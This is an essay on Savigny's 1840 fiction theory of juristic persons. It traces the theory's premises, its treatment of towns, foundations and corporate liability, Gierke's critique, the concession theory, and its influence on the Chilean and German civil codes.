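# Savigny's fiction theory of juristic persons

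## Savigny's starting point: only human beings hold rights by nature

The fiction theory of juristic persons, which the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny put in its classic form in 1840, holds that only individual human beings have rights by nature. A town, a guild or a charitable foundation has rights because the law treats it as if it were a person. Lawyers argued over the theory for the rest of the nineteenth century, and it has come up again in the debate over whether legislators could give AI systems legal capacity.

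Suppose a town owns a wood and, through its officers, sells timber and sues a neighbour who has moved the boundary stones. A hundred years later, everyone who lived there at the time of the purchase has died and other people have taken their places. Nobody has sold or inherited the wood, and the owner is still the same. The first inhabitants cannot be the owner, because they are dead. The present ones do not own it in the way that three sisters own a house, since none of them has a share to sell or lose by moving away. Savigny held that the right belongs to an "ideal whole" and not to the members, even all of them taken together. Fleischer (2023) quotes this passage, from the later pages of the work, in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*. It does not yet explain how an ideal whole can own anything, and Savigny began that explanation with human beings.

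### Savigny and the law of his day

Savigny (1779–1861) made his name with a book on possession (1803), taught at the new university in Berlin and eventually sat in the Prussian cabinet. In 1814 he opposed a proposal to give Germany a civil code on the French model. He argued that law grows out of the spirit of a people through the slow development of custom, and that legal scholars then put it in order. This idea became the programme of the "historical school". According to Kennedy (2010), in *Savigny's Family/Patrimony Distinction*, Savigny also held that the law Germans actually lived under was a rational system built on a universal principle. Some readers think the two ideas are incompatible. Savigny developed the second in the eight volumes of his *System des heutigen römischen Rechts* (System of Today's Roman Law, 1840–1849).

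"Today's" in that title means that Savigny was describing law still in use in Germany, not writing a history of Rome. For centuries, German courts had applied the Roman law of Justinian's sixth-century compilation, adapted by custom, wherever local law gave no answer. Some large territories had since enacted codes (Prussia in 1794, Baden in 1809, Austria in 1811), but much of Germany had not, and there a judge in 1840 still looked up the Roman texts to decide a dispute about a debt or a legacy. Kuhlenbeck (1897), in *Von den Pandekten*, points out that, strictly, Roman law had been the law of each separate territory, and no longer a common law of Germany, since the old Empire ended in 1806. It still linked the German legal systems through scholarship. Law faculties also decided appeals, so a professor's view of who can own a wood could decide an actual ownership dispute.

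### Rights, holders and capacity

The universal principle concerns people with free wills living side by side. Savigny wrote in the first volume that human beings are in constant contact with one another, and can live together without getting in each other's way only if an invisible boundary secures each of them a free space. Law is the rule that fixes this boundary. A right is then a power that belongs to one person, a region in which that person's will rules. For example, the owner of a garden may dig it over or let it run wild, and everyone else has to keep out.

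Savigny treats each right as one side of a *legal relationship*, separated out by lawyers for study. Reuter (2017), in *Das Rechtsverhältnis im Internationalen Privatrecht bei Savigny*, divides this relationship into a material element, the facts of the case, and a formal element, the legal rules that apply to them. Reuter also counts relations between a person and a thing as legal relationships. In the pages on persons, however, Savigny speaks only of relations between one person and another. This makes the question of the wood pressing, because if every legal relationship has a person at each end, a town that can sue its neighbour must in some sense be a person.

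A *holder* of rights is whoever stands at one of those ends. *Legal capacity* (Rechtsfähigkeit) is the ability to hold rights and owe duties. It differs from the ability to act (Handlungsfähigkeit), which means being able to bring about legal results by one's own conduct. A newborn child who inherits a house owns it at once, and owes any debts that come with it, but cannot sell it, so a guardian has to do so on the child's behalf. Savigny kept the two abilities apart. *Mensch und „Person“* (Hetterich 2016) accordingly treats Savigny's account of the ability to act separately, together with the question of how legal relationships arise and end. Like the newborn, the town cannot sign a deed, but that alone does not prove that it cannot own a wood.

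### Earlier answers

Roman jurists called a body such as a town or a guild a *universitas*, and held that a debt owed to the universitas was not owed to its individual members. In *Das Problem der juristischen Persönlichkeit*, Binder (1907) regards this as a working rule with no theory behind it, which the Romans adopted because they needed to know who could sue whom. The first theory came from the canonists, medieval Church lawyers who had to decide whether rules written for people also applied to organised bodies. They had to settle, for example, whether such a body could swear an oath, commit a wrong, stand godparent or be excommunicated by a bishop.

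In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV, a canonist, wrote of a college "feigned" to be one person, and from such phrases came the term *persona ficta*, or fictitious person. Scholars dispute what Innocent meant. Otto von Gierke, the leading critic of the fiction theory later in the nineteenth century, regarded him as the founder of the modern doctrine, who had clearly stated a Roman idea that juristic persons exist only in thought. Binder grants that Innocent's fiction is connected to the modern one but thinks Innocent had a narrower purpose. A universitas has no body or will and acts only through its members, so rules that presuppose a body and a will do not fit it, and in particular it cannot do wrong.

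What happened next gives Binder's reading some support. Later jurists took over the same fiction and drew the opposite conclusion from it. Oldradus, one of them, reasoned that if the law feigns a person it feigns a soul along with it, and whatever has a soul can sin and take its punishment. A phrase that served both sides so readily looks more like a tool for reaching a wanted result than a settled view of what a corporation is. (It does not, of course, tell us what Innocent privately believed.)

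The natural lawyers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, who derived law from reason, kept the old vocabulary but changed its meaning. By "moral person" they meant the members themselves, seen collectively. Kreittmayr, the commentator on the Bavarian code, explained that it takes a mental abstraction to picture the united individuals as a single body rather than one by one. The corporation law of the Prussian code of 1794 rests on the same doctrine. The doctrine works well enough for a partnership of living people, but less well for the wood, because the collection of inhabitants in the first year and the collection a century later have nobody in common. Savigny's remark that the owner is not even all the members taken together directly contradicts the doctrine.

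### The argument of § 60

The second volume of Savigny's *System des heutigen Römischen Rechts* (1840) opens with § 60. The section has been available in English since 1884 in *Jural Relations*, a translation of the book on persons. Binder thought the modern problem of juristic persons begins here, since earlier writers had set natural and moral persons side by side without asking what law has to do with persons.

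Savigny reasons that every legal relationship is a relation of one person to another, so one must ask who can be the holder, or subject, of such a relationship. This is the question of legal capacity. He answers it from the premise that all law exists for the sake of the moral freedom inherent in each individual human being. He concludes that the original concept of the person must coincide with the concept of the human being, and that "every individual human being, and only the individual human being, has legal capacity" ("Jeder einzelne Mensch, und nur der einzelne Mensch, ist rechtsfähig").

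If law exists to protect the freedom of each human being, it is easy to see why *every* human being should be able to hold rights, as the formula claims, but harder to see why *only* human beings should. A town's ownership of a wood may serve the freedom of the people who gather fuel there, so law could have a wholly human purpose even if some holders of rights were not human. Binder admits that the inference looks hasty and draws on Savigny's account of rights to supply what he takes to be the missing step. If a right is a region in which an individual will rules, then exercising a right means exercising a will, in the moral sense of the word, and only a being with such a will can really hold a right.

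A passage in the first volume, reprinted in Pahlow (2013), *Rechts- und Verfassungsgeschichte II*, supports the same view. In it, Savigny calls a human being's power over himself and his own forces the foundation of all true rights. Property and contractual claims, he says, have value for us as artificial extensions of those forces, like new organs added to the body. He refused to call the underlying power a right because he thought ownership of one's own body would lead in the end to a right to suicide. On this view, there can be no right without somebody whose powers it extends, and the natural candidate is a human being.

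But if holding rights depends on having a will, infants and people with severe mental illness become doubtful cases. At least one later jurist, Bierling, accepted this consequence. Binder reports his view that only a human being in full possession of reason is a real subject of rights. Savigny did not take this view. In the sections after § 60 he treats the limits of natural capacity as a question of when a human life begins and ends, with no test of reason in between. Georg Friedrich Puchta, who took over the fiction theory from him, tried to solve the problem by speaking of the mere *possibility* of a will, which all human beings share whatever their individual qualities.

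### The debt to Kant

Scholars generally see Immanuel Kant's influence in the premise about moral freedom. Fleischer reads § 60 as following Kant's ethics of the person, and the similarity is clearest in the definition of law. For Kant, law is the set of conditions under which one person's free choice can coexist with another's according to a universal law of freedom. Savigny expresses nearly the same idea through the image of an invisible boundary between free beings. Like Kant, he also gives law and morality separate roles. Law serves morality by securing room for each individual will to develop its own moral power, but it does not enforce morality's commands.

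The extent of the debt is less certain. Binder, who did most to bring out the philosophical side of Savigny, did not claim to prove a close tie to any single philosopher, and he noted that the biographies do not discuss Savigny's philosophical education. Other jurists, including Rudolf von Jhering, traced the doctrine of the will to Hegel, which Binder thought mistaken. Binder claimed only that the *System* rests on a concept of moral personality common to Kant and the philosophers after him, and the evidence seems to support little more than this. Savigny had also written, in the introduction to the historical school's journal, that no human existence is completely single and separate and that every individual is at the same time a member of a higher whole, a view that seems to fit poorly with § 60.

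Kant defined the will as a capacity of *rational beings* to act on principles, whereas Savigny's formula refers to *human beings*. In 1840 the two classes had, for all practical purposes, the same adult members, and Savigny gives no sign of having considered a being that belonged to only one of them. But he justifies rights by moral freedom and assigns them by whether someone is human, so a reader could in principle accept his justification and still dispute that being human is the right criterion.

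### What positive law can change

Savigny called the identity of person and human being *original*, but he held that positive law, the law in force among a particular people, can modify it in two ways. It can deny legal capacity to some human beings, and it can grant legal capacity to entities that are not human beings.

Positive law can restrict the principle that "every" human being has legal capacity by denying that capacity, wholly or in part, to some individuals. The sentence in § 60 names no examples, but the plainest is the Roman slave, who could own nothing. Savigny goes on to discuss three cases of reduced capacity in connection with the Roman doctrine of status, under which a person's position depended on freedom, citizenship and place in a family. Hetterich therefore describes Savigny's concept of legal capacity as graded.

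Positive law could restrict natural capacity in modern Europe as well as in Rome. The Prussian code of 1794 refused to tolerate slavery and forbade the king's subjects to bind themselves to it, but it let foreigners on a temporary stay keep their rights over slaves they had brought with them, subject to limits on life-threatening abuse. The Austrian code of 1811 stated more firmly that every human being has inborn rights, evident to reason, and therefore counts as a person. By 1888, as the extracts in Pahlow show, the drafters of the German civil code were calling the recognition of every human being's legal capacity a command of reason and ethics. Savigny would probably not have objected, but his § 60 describes what positive law can do, and natural capacity in his sense is a starting point from which a legal order can depart, even unjustly.

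Positive law can also extend legal capacity beyond human beings, as an exception to the rule that only they have it. Much later argument relies on the sentence in which Savigny says this. In Binder's quotation, which modernises the spelling, Savigny writes that legal capacity can be transferred to "irgend etwas außer den einzelnen Menschen" (anything at all besides individual human beings), and that a juristic person can be artificially formed in this way. He writes *etwas* ("something") rather than naming groups or associations, and he sets no condition here about members, a will or a purpose. His verb, *übertragen*, means to transfer or carry over, which implies that capacity belongs originally to human beings and that positive law transfers it to something else.

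The breadth of that phrase does not show that Savigny had thought through every case it could cover. It comes in an opening paragraph, and the discussion soon turns to towns, guilds and foundations. Savigny also claims only that positive law can do this, and gives no reason for doing it in any particular case. Still, nothing in the sentence limits the power to groups of people, so any such limit has to come from elsewhere in Savigny or from the reader.

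Binder thought that extending legal personality beyond human beings conflicted with Savigny's premise. He argued that if legal personality is at bottom moral personality, it cannot be extended to anything that is not human, and that calling the result a fiction merely admits this. Savigny's image of the added organs offers a partial answer. On his account, property is already an artificial extension of human powers, so giving it an artificial holder departs less from the premise than Binder suggests. The artificial holder still lacks the moral freedom from which the premise began, as Savigny openly acknowledged. He dropped the natural lawyers' term "moral person" partly because, as Fleischer quotes him, the concept has no connection with moral relations, and partly because the term suggests a contrast with immoral people.

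## How the fiction works and where it stops

Savigny states his premise in § 60 and begins his theory of juristic persons more than two hundred pages later, in § 85. After discussing human beings and how positive law can restrict their legal capacity, he turns to the opposite case, in which legal capacity is extended to "artificial subjects assumed by mere fiction". He calls such a subject a juristic person, meaning a person that lawyers assume for legal purposes only. In the full definition, which Fleischer reprints, the juristic person holds rights *alongside* individual human beings. So if 2,000 people live in a town, there are 2,001 possible owners, and when the town buys a wood, none of the residents acquires any part of it.

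### Property and nothing else

Savigny limits the fiction in two ways. First, it applies only in private law, which governs relations between people as owners, buyers or creditors. A town may also levy taxes and keep order, but Savigny does not count those powers as part of its being a juristic person. Second, within private law the fiction covers property but not the family, since a town cannot marry or have children.

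The German word for property here is *Vermögen*, which includes a person's claims and debts as well as the things they own. Savigny says that property by its nature extends power, securing and increasing free activity, and that this applies equally to juristic persons and human beings. But on his own account a town has no free activity to increase. He seems to need the weaker claim that property can be separated from whoever has it. A wood yields the same timber whoever owns it, and one person can manage it for another, whereas nobody can be a husband on someone else's behalf. After going through the legal relationships open to a juristic person, Savigny defines it more briefly as an artificially assumed subject capable of property.

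The French jurist Gaston Jèze reportedly said that he had never had lunch with a juristic person. Another jurist, Jean-Claude Soyer, replied that he hadn't either, but had often seen one pay the bill. Savigny's definition allows a juristic person to do things like pay a bill.

Savigny's restriction of juristic persons to property matters when somebody injures one without causing it financial loss. In 1905 a joint-stock company asked the Swiss Federal Court for money as satisfaction for insulting letters it had received. Nobody had made the insults public, so the company's credit had not suffered. The court thought the claim would be barred only if the company were a fictitious person, as the older doctrine held. Citing Gierke, it rejected that doctrine and held that a company has a right to respect for its personality just as a human being does. Fleischer considers such a right hard to justify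 on the fiction theory, but Savigny did not accept rights of personality for human beings either, so the fiction is not the only obstacle. The German Federal Court of Justice, which leans towards the fiction theory, now protects a company's reputation as an employer or a business. However, German courts mostly refuse companies money for non-material harm, on the ground that a company has no need for satisfaction.

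Savigny's narrow definition also explains why he replaced "moral person" with "juristic person", which indicates only the purpose for which lawyers assume the person exists. French lawyers kept *personne morale*, and one French reader of Savigny objected that the words had never suggested to him a contrast with immoral people.

### Towns, guilds, hospitals and the treasury

In § 86 Savigny describes the kinds of juristic person. Some are corporations, which have members. They include communes (towns and villages) and voluntary corporations, such as guilds, for which he uses the Roman word *collegia*. Others are foundations, which have no members. The state is also a juristic person when it appears as an owner or debtor, and lawyers call it the *fiscus* in that role.

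The "ideal whole" that owns a corporation's property is ideal in the sense that it exists in thought. Because it is separate from the corporation's members, it outlasts them, and even all the current members together are not the owner. Suppose all 2,000 inhabitants vote to divide the wood among themselves. If they owned it jointly, their unanimous vote would settle the matter. On Savigny's view, the wood belongs to someone else, so they need authority to dispose of it, much as a guardian needs authority to sell a child's house.

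A corporation at least has members. But suppose a merchant dies and leaves a house and 20,000 thalers for a hospital for the sick poor. The patients come and go and have no say in how the hospital is run, the administrators look after money that isn't theirs, and the merchant is dead. Anyone who thinks a juristic person is simply its members under a collective name must either find members for the hospital or deny that it is a juristic person.

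Beseler (1847), in *System des gemeinen deutschen Privatrechts*, reports that the jurist Roßhirt refused to treat charitable foundations as juristic persons, and that another jurist, Mühlenbruch, refuted him. Mühlenbruch had also written on the dispute over the estate of Johann Friedrich Städel, a Frankfurt banker who left his fortune and his pictures to an art institute set up by his will. Städel's relatives claimed the estate on the ground that the institute did not yet exist when he died. The question was becoming more pressing because, as Beseler also notes, founders had moved on from churches and charities to purposes of public benefit in general.

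Foundations fit Savigny's theory better than any other kind of juristic person, but they are also the least Roman kind. He wrote in § 60 that the law can treat "something" as a holder of rights, and that could be a fund with a purpose as easily as a group of townspeople. Blanch Nougués (2007) traces to Savigny the modern civil-law division of juristic persons into corporations, which are based on people, and foundations, which are based on assets, follow the founder's will and act through administrators. The Roman jurists had no concept of a foundation, or of a juristic person in general. Both concepts took until the early nineteenth century to develop, so this part of Savigny's system of "today's Roman law" is more modern than Roman.

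Savigny calls the fiscus, or state treasury, the greatest and most important of all juristic persons. German lawyers had long distinguished a treasury of this kind from the prince. The prince's commands lay outside private law, but a builder with an unpaid bill could sue the treasury as he would any other customer. Juristic personality is limited to private law, so the state acts as a juristic person when it buys flour for the army but not when it conscripts soldiers.

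These examples come from what the modern scholar Hans Kiefner called a "pre-industrial idyll". Prussia had introduced the joint-stock company for railways in 1838, yet the *System* never mentions it. Savigny discussed "industrial corporations" only in a later work of 1853. Kiefner thinks he did not regard them as juristic persons, while Werner Flume, a leading twentieth-century writer on private law, thinks he did.

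### Acting through other people

A newborn child can own a house without doing anything, and so can a town. But buying a house requires consent, and only a being that thinks and wills can consent. Savigny solves this problem through representation. A guardian acts for a child or for a person with severe mental illness, and the legal effects apply to the ward. Human beings act for a juristic person in the same way. The law of guardianship determines who acts for the child, and the town's constitution (its internal rules about offices and powers) determines who acts for the town.

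When a mayor buys a house for a town, the mayor decides and signs, and the only will involved is the mayor's. The law assigns the results to the town, such as ownership of the house or the debt for its price, but the fiction does not give the town an imaginary will.

Savigny refused to extend the fiction to crimes. In § 94 he says that criminal law deals with the human being as one who thinks, wills and feels, whereas a juristic person is only a being that has property, and so lies entirely outside criminal law. In § 95 he reaches the same conclusion about delicts, the private wrongs, such as fraud, for which a victim can sue. Every "true" delict requires intention or negligence, and so a state of mind for which someone can be held to account. We can no more assume such a state of mind in a juristic person than in young children or the insane. Fleischer finds a second reason in Savigny's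 model, which is that the law grants a juristic person a limited sphere of activity, and wrongs fall outside it.

Suppose that in 1841 a mayor, acting within his powers, buys a meadow for his town for 3,000 thalers. The town then owns the meadow and owes the price. The seller cannot demand payment from the mayor or any inhabitant.

To pay the seller, the mayor borrows 2,000 thalers from a brewer. The town owes this debt too, so the brewer can seek repayment from the wood and the meadow but not from the inhabitants' own houses. Under a text by the jurist Ulpian in Justinian's Digest, a loan binds a town only if the money went to its benefit. Otherwise, only the people who made the contract are liable. If the mayor had gambled the money away, the brewer would have to seek repayment from him.

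The mayor then forges a map and uses it to persuade a neighbour that a row of oaks belongs to the town. The oaks are worth 300 thalers. The town fells them, sells them in a hurry for 200, and puts the money in the town chest. On Savigny's view, only the mayor has committed fraud. Ulpian also doubted that the people of a town could commit fraud, but he allowed an action against them for whatever had reached them through their administrators' fraud. Under that rule, the neighbour recovers 200 thalers from the town. For the other 100 he has to sue the mayor, who may be unable to pay.

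### The bloodless ghost

The best-known attack on the theory is Gierke's. In a 1902 address, he called its juristic person a creation out of nothing. He said that law is a world of real things and asked what this "bloodless ghost" was doing there, a scarecrow dressed as a human being and set beside people of flesh and blood.

Gierke's answer to the question of who owns the wood rests on his *real-entity theory*, which holds that an organised group is a "real and full person" like an individual, except that it is composed of other persons. It has capacity in public as well as private law, and in private law its capacity goes beyond property. It cannot have family rights, because those depend on being a human individual, but it has some rights that no individual has, such as a corporation's power over its own members. It can also will and act. Gierke speaks of an *organ* rather than a representative,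 who is one person acting for another. When the mayor signs a contract, the town itself acts, roughly as a person does when her hand signs. The English historian Frederic Maitland, who translated part of Gierke's work in 1900, described the German group-person as "a living organism and a real person".

Several later scholars replied that Savigny did not hold the view Gierke attributed to him. The legal historian Franz Wieacker and others read the fiction as what German lawyers call a *Rechtsfolgenverweisung*, a rule that applies the legal consequences of one case to another. Roman magistrates used such fictions. When a foreigner sued over a theft, the magistrate could instruct the judge to decide as if the foreigner were a Roman citizen. Nobody concluded from this that he was a citizen or that he did not exist. On this reading, Savigny applies the rules about owning, claiming and owing to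 a town and says nothing about what a town is. Flume argued that Savigny never asks whether the thing behind the juristic person is real. Fleischer sides with them and quotes Daniel Damler's remark that taking no interest in a phenomenon is not the same as denying its existence.

Savigny's wording mostly supports this. He describes the *subject* as artificial, not the town, and his account of corporations takes it for granted that they have members who come and go. Gierke's phrase "creation out of nothing" is therefore unfair to him. (Savigny did write of "mere fiction", so the misreading is easy to understand.)

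The reply defends Savigny's meaning but doesn't show that Gierke was wrong about groups. A town council can pass a budget that no single councillor would have drawn up, and it isn't absurd to call that the council's will. Gierke's theory is based on such a will, which Savigny's does not need. An institution such as a hospital is harder for Gierke to explain. He said that its soul is the founder's will, implanted from outside, and its body is an arrangement through which people continue to serve that will. But a dead founder's written wishes do not seem much more real than Savigny's fiction.

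### Liability without a will

The mayor's fraud raises a harder problem, which the scholars' reply to Gierke does not address. A contract requires a will, just as a fraud does. If the law can make the town bear the results of the mayor's decision to buy a meadow, why can't it do the same when he decides to forge a map?

Savigny could correctly answer that a guardian who cheats a third party does not make the child a cheat, but the comparison is weaker for wrongs than it was for contracts. A child does not usually choose its guardian and will grow up to answer for its own conduct, whereas a town picks its officers and can only ever act through them. If their wrongs never count as the town's, the town can never do wrong, however badly it picks them, yet it keeps the benefit of everything they do properly.

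The argument that wrongs lie outside a juristic person's sphere is also weak. A legal system can make an employer pay when his coachman runs someone over, even though he didn't hire the coachman to do that. Damages are a debt of money, and Savigny's juristic person can owe money.

Some leading Romanists who otherwise sided with Savigny disagreed with him on this point. Heinrich Dernburg called the immunity impractical and contrary to people's sense of justice, and Bernhard Windscheid thought it unfair for a juristic person to escape liability. Gierke considered the question the surest test of whether a jurist thought in a German or a Roman way. He held that a group commits the wrongs that its constitutional organ commits when acting as such and within its competence. By 1893, after some wavering, the Reichsgericht, the highest court of the German Empire, had adopted his view. Section 31 of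 the German Civil Code, in force from 1900, then made associations liable for the wrongs their representatives commit in carrying out their duties, and the code applies the same rule to public bodies such as towns. Under the code, the neighbour could claim the full 300 thalers from the town.

The drafters of § 31 avoided taking sides and appealed to expediency and the needs of commerce, though many writers regard the provision as a victory for Gierke. They reasoned that a corporation gains the ability to act from its representatives, so it should also bear the disadvantages of having them. It should not leave injured people to sue the representative, which is often fruitless. This argument does not require the town to have a will. English courts had reached a similar result early in the nineteenth century through vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong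 even when the employer is not at fault.

The objection therefore defeats Savigny's conclusion in § 95 but not the fiction. A legislator who can hold the town to the mayor's contracts can also make it pay for his frauds, provided the legislator gives up the idea that only someone personally at fault can owe damages. Gierke's version also has a problem. No town's constitution gives its mayor the power to forge maps, so "within its competence" has to mean something like "while doing the job". A court must then decide which wrongs are close enough to the job, and English judges face much the same question without assuming that the employer is a living organism.

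Punishment is harder to apply to corporations because it expresses blame as well as taking money. Lord Thurlow, an English Lord Chancellor, is said to have scoffed at the idea of a corporate conscience, since corporations have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Gierke thought corporations could conceivably be punished but admitted that German law did not do so. In 1883 the Reichsgericht held that only a physical person, not a "feigned collective unit", could commit a crime. German criminal law still follows that principle, although authorities can impose regulatory fines on corporations.

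Other countries have gone further. In 1909 the United States Supreme Court saw no good reason why corporations should not be charged with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents", at least for offences that consist in deliberately doing what a statute forbids. Since 1994, French law has punished juristic persons, except the state, for offences that their organs or representatives commit on their behalf. Both rules attribute a human being's acts or knowledge to the corporation, as Savigny did with contracts.

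## State approval, concession theory and nineteenth-century law

In § 89 of the *System*, which covers how juristic persons begin and end, Savigny holds that people cannot create one simply by agreeing to do so. They need the state's approval. Twelve weavers starting a reading club in 1841, for example, would need it if they wanted the club itself to own its books and a cottage to keep them in, as would a merchant who wanted to found a hospital.

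Savigny claims that the requirement of state approval has a juristic reason, independent of politics. In a passage that Fleischer reprints, he says that a human being's bodily appearance carries a claim to legal capacity, so anyone who meets him can see that he has rights. A juristic person has no body, so when the law transfers human capacity to it, this "natural credential" is missing, and only the will of the highest power can make up for that. He adds that if private people could create juristic persons as they pleased, the state of the law would inevitably become highly uncertain, even apart from the opportunities for dishonest people to abuse the power.

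Savigny was understandably worried that outsiders might not know whether a juristic person existed. A bookseller who supplies a club of twelve weavers on credit needs to know whether the club or its members owe him the money. A brewer who is owed money by one of the weavers may discover that the man's savings now belong to a club nobody had heard of. Both creditors need a public sign that the club exists, but it doesn't follow that an official should decide whether it may exist.

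Savigny thought state approval could be tacit, as when the authorities know about a body, tolerate it and treat it as an owner. Most towns and villages had no founding act because they were older than the state, at least in its present form. He called their existence natural or necessary, and that of associations and foundations artificial. Andrés Bello, who drafted Chile's civil code, took this to mean that the people of a town are a juristic person without any act of the legislature or government, as Hanisch Espíndola reports in *La influencia de Savigny en Bello en materia de personas jurídicas*.

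These allowances fit badly with Savigny's statement that *every* juristic person needs state approval. Tacit approval partly resolves the conflict, since states had let their old towns own property for centuries. But if silence is enough, the will of the highest power looks more like a failure to object than an act of creation. The state treasury is an even odder case, because the state had nobody to ask for permission to own property.

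### Whether the fiction requires the concession

The *concession theory* holds that a juristic person can come into being only with the state's permission. It concerns who may create a juristic person, while the fiction theory concerns what a juristic person is. Lawyers often conflate the two, partly because Savigny held both.

In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1926) traced the fiction theory to the canonists and the concession theory to the rise of the national state. Rulers who claimed complete sovereignty had rivals in religious congregations, communes and guilds. The quickest way to defeat these groups was to treat each one as a conspiracy unless it could show an express grant of its powers. Dewey thought the word "concession" probably owed something to Roman law. In the Digest, the jurist Gaius makes the right to form a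 universitas depend on statutes, decrees of the senate and imperial constitutions. Gaius was writing in about 161 AD, when the Empire was centralising, and he does not mention real or fictitious persons.

As an expositor of Roman law, Savigny could have taken a rule about state permission from it whether or not he accepted the fiction theory. The rule also seems to have had political origins, which is a reason to examine his claim to have found a purely juristic reason for it, though they don't refute that claim.

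Dewey concluded that the fiction and concession theories have nothing essential in common. A supporter of the concession theory holds that groups get their legal power from the state, and can be indifferent to whether groups are real. A state can license doctors without claiming to create them, and someone who thinks a reading club is as real as its members can likewise want it to need police approval.

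Savigny argues from the fiction to the need for state permission, and incorporation by registration is a good test of that argument. Britain introduced registration for companies in 1844. France stopped requiring government authorisation for joint-stock companies in 1867, and the North German Confederation did so in 1870. Suppose a statute provides that any seven people who adopt rules, name their officers and enter their club in a public register form a juristic person. When a group of weavers applies to register a reading club, the clerk checks that their papers are complete but has no power to judge whether the club is desirable. His entry creates a new owner of property, which is fully artificial in Savigny's sense. A bookseller dealing with the club can confirm its existence in the register about as well as he could if it had a body.

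A defender of Savigny could reply that the legislature has approved all such clubs in advance by a general statute, which his phrase "the will of the highest power" is wide enough to cover. But the concession theory then means only that nothing has legal capacity unless the law confers it. This follows from the fiction, and even Savigny's opponents could accept it. The weavers would have been affected by a stronger claim, that an official must approve each club separately. That claim does not follow from Savigny's point about the missing body without a further premise, such as that private associations are dangerous or that registers are unreliable.

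Neither the fiction theory nor the concession theory consistently favoured one side in practice. According to Dewey, both at first helped to limit the power of corporate bodies. Legislatures could conveniently restrict a bank or a railway through its charter. But they could also grant generous powers, which courts could then interpret generously, and a corporation considered too fictitious to commit a wrong had, as Dewey put it, "considerable room in which to manoeuvre". People who regarded groups as real used the idea both to make trade unions liable for damage and to protect groups from outside control. Others denied that unions were persons, both to obstruct collective bargaining and to keep union funds out of reach of creditors.

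Dewey also noted a case where separating the fiction and concession theories would have helped. If a company exists only by one state's grant, it is hard to explain how it can do business in another. Since imaginary creatures are "notoriously nimble", this difficulty does not arise if the company is merely a fiction.

He inferred that lawyers should argue about particular rights and duties without relying on a general idea of personality. His examples show that the theories did not dictate results, but they don't show that the theories have no consequences, because lawyers who want a particular result may reason badly from the theory they hold.

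### Beseler and Gierke on the role of the state

In 1847 Georg Beseler, a leading scholar of native German law, argued that juristic persons could arise not only through the will of the state but also through a natural growth of law, rooted in what he called the Germans' spirit of association. His *System des gemeinen deutschen Privatrechts* describes medieval charities, many of them founded by people making provision for their souls. These were usually juristic persons, and their administrators normally answered only to Church or secular authorities, which supervised them. The example favours Beseler, because supervising a charity is different from creating it. Savigny could answer that supervision implies tacit approval. The history therefore fits both accounts. This is a weakness of tacit approval as an explanation, since it is hard to think of a surviving institution that it would not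 cover.

Beseler, who sat in the National Assembly of 1848, wanted to overcome official distrust of private associations. The German Confederation had banned political associations in 1832, and a weavers' reading club might well have attracted police attention. Beseler's pupil Gierke continued the campaign and argued for registration instead of case-by-case permission.

Gierke thought groups were real persons, but he accepted that the state had a say in their legal personality. In 1895 he wrote that a group is a person only because of a legal rule, and that the law can grant or refuse personality to groups as it likes, though it contradicts the idea of law if it does so arbitrarily. He said much the same of individuals, whom the law does not create but who count as persons only so far as it recognises them. In *Das Wesen der menschlichen Verbände* (1902), he suggests that legal recognition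 gives groups only what matches their actual nature.

Suppose a state registers singing clubs but turns away a miners' union. For Gierke, the state has failed to recognise a person that already exists. Savigny could call the refusal unwise, or unfair to the miners, but the union itself has lost nothing to which it had a natural claim. On either view, the union cannot sue. According to Detlef Kleindiek, a modern company lawyer, the two views differ over how the state is involved in making group persons, not whether it is.

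Gierke's qualification is attractive, but he needs a way to distinguish arbitrary refusals from legitimate ones. The claim that groups are real doesn't provide one, since a gang of smugglers is also a real group. Views on free incorporation also did not follow views on the nature of groups. Fleischer says that Germanists and Romanists were each divided over free incorporation, and rejects the familiar picture that Germanists favoured it and Romanists opposed it.

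### Chile's "fictitious person"

Savigny's influence on legislation is clearest in Chile. Article 545 of the Civil Code of 1855 defines a juristic person as "a fictitious person, capable of exercising rights and contracting obligations", and capable of being represented in and out of court. Bello's notes to his draft of 1853 cite §§ 85–102 of the *System*, which he read in a French translation. His textbook of Roman law also has an appendix on the subject, which he described as a short extract from Savigny's doctrine.

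The case would be weaker without those notes, because Bello could also draw on older codes, as Hanisch Espíndola points out. The Louisiana code of 1825 already called a corporation an intellectual being, created by law, which stays the same as its members succeed one another. Finding that idea in the Chilean code would not by itself show where it came from. But the terms "juristic person" and "fictitious person" do come from Savigny.

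Bello also adopted the requirement of state approval. Under article 546, a corporation or foundation is not a juristic person unless a law has established it or the President has approved it. Separate laws governed the nation, the treasury, the municipalities and the churches, an arrangement that Hanisch Espíndola connects with Savigny's distinction between necessary and artificial juristic persons. Commercial companies also had their own rules. However, Bello's definition does not repeat Savigny's restriction to property.

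The Brazilian jurist Augusto Teixeira de Freitas objected that no fiction was involved, and preferred to speak of persons of "ideal existence". Dalmacio Vélez Sarsfield, who wrote Argentina's civil code, also attacked Bello's scheme, but Ecuador, Colombia and El Salvador adopted Bello's code, including its fictitious person. Abarca, in *Savigny y el historicismo jurídico*, notes that the new American republics received Savigny's ideas quite differently, and that the ideas resonated especially in the Chilean code.

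In 2011 Chile amended its Civil Code to replace the President's approval of associations and foundations with a system of registration. Article 545 still calls a juristic person a fictitious person, which suggests that the fiction does not require a concession from the state.

### Prussia and the German Civil Code

Prussia required state approval long before Savigny wrote. Its code of 1794 gave corporate rights only to state-approved societies with a lasting purpose of public benefit. The railway law of 1838 and the general law on joint-stock companies of 1843 also required companies to have the crown's approval. Savigny joined the cabinet in 1842 with responsibility for revising legislation, so he may have had some part in the 1843 law, but the policy did not come from his theory.

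The *System* does not discuss joint-stock companies, but according to Hanisch Espíndola's summary, § 86 counts industrial companies as corporations if the state has conferred personality on them. This gives Flume some support in his dispute with Kiefner, at least for companies with a royal grant. Kiefner observed that Savigny certainly did not invent the theory to fit the joint-stock company into private law, although it could have served that purpose from the start.

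Savigny's theory also suited companies with a single owner. He wrote in § 89 that a voluntary corporation needs three members to begin but can continue with one. He relied on a text in the Digest, under which a universitas reduced to one member can still sue and be sued, because everyone's right has passed to that member and the name of the universitas remains. Gierke thought this impossible for a modern corporation, because its living body was a plurality of people and one person could not have a common will distinct from his own. He concluded that a company with one shareholder ceased to be a legal person and that a court could dissolve it.

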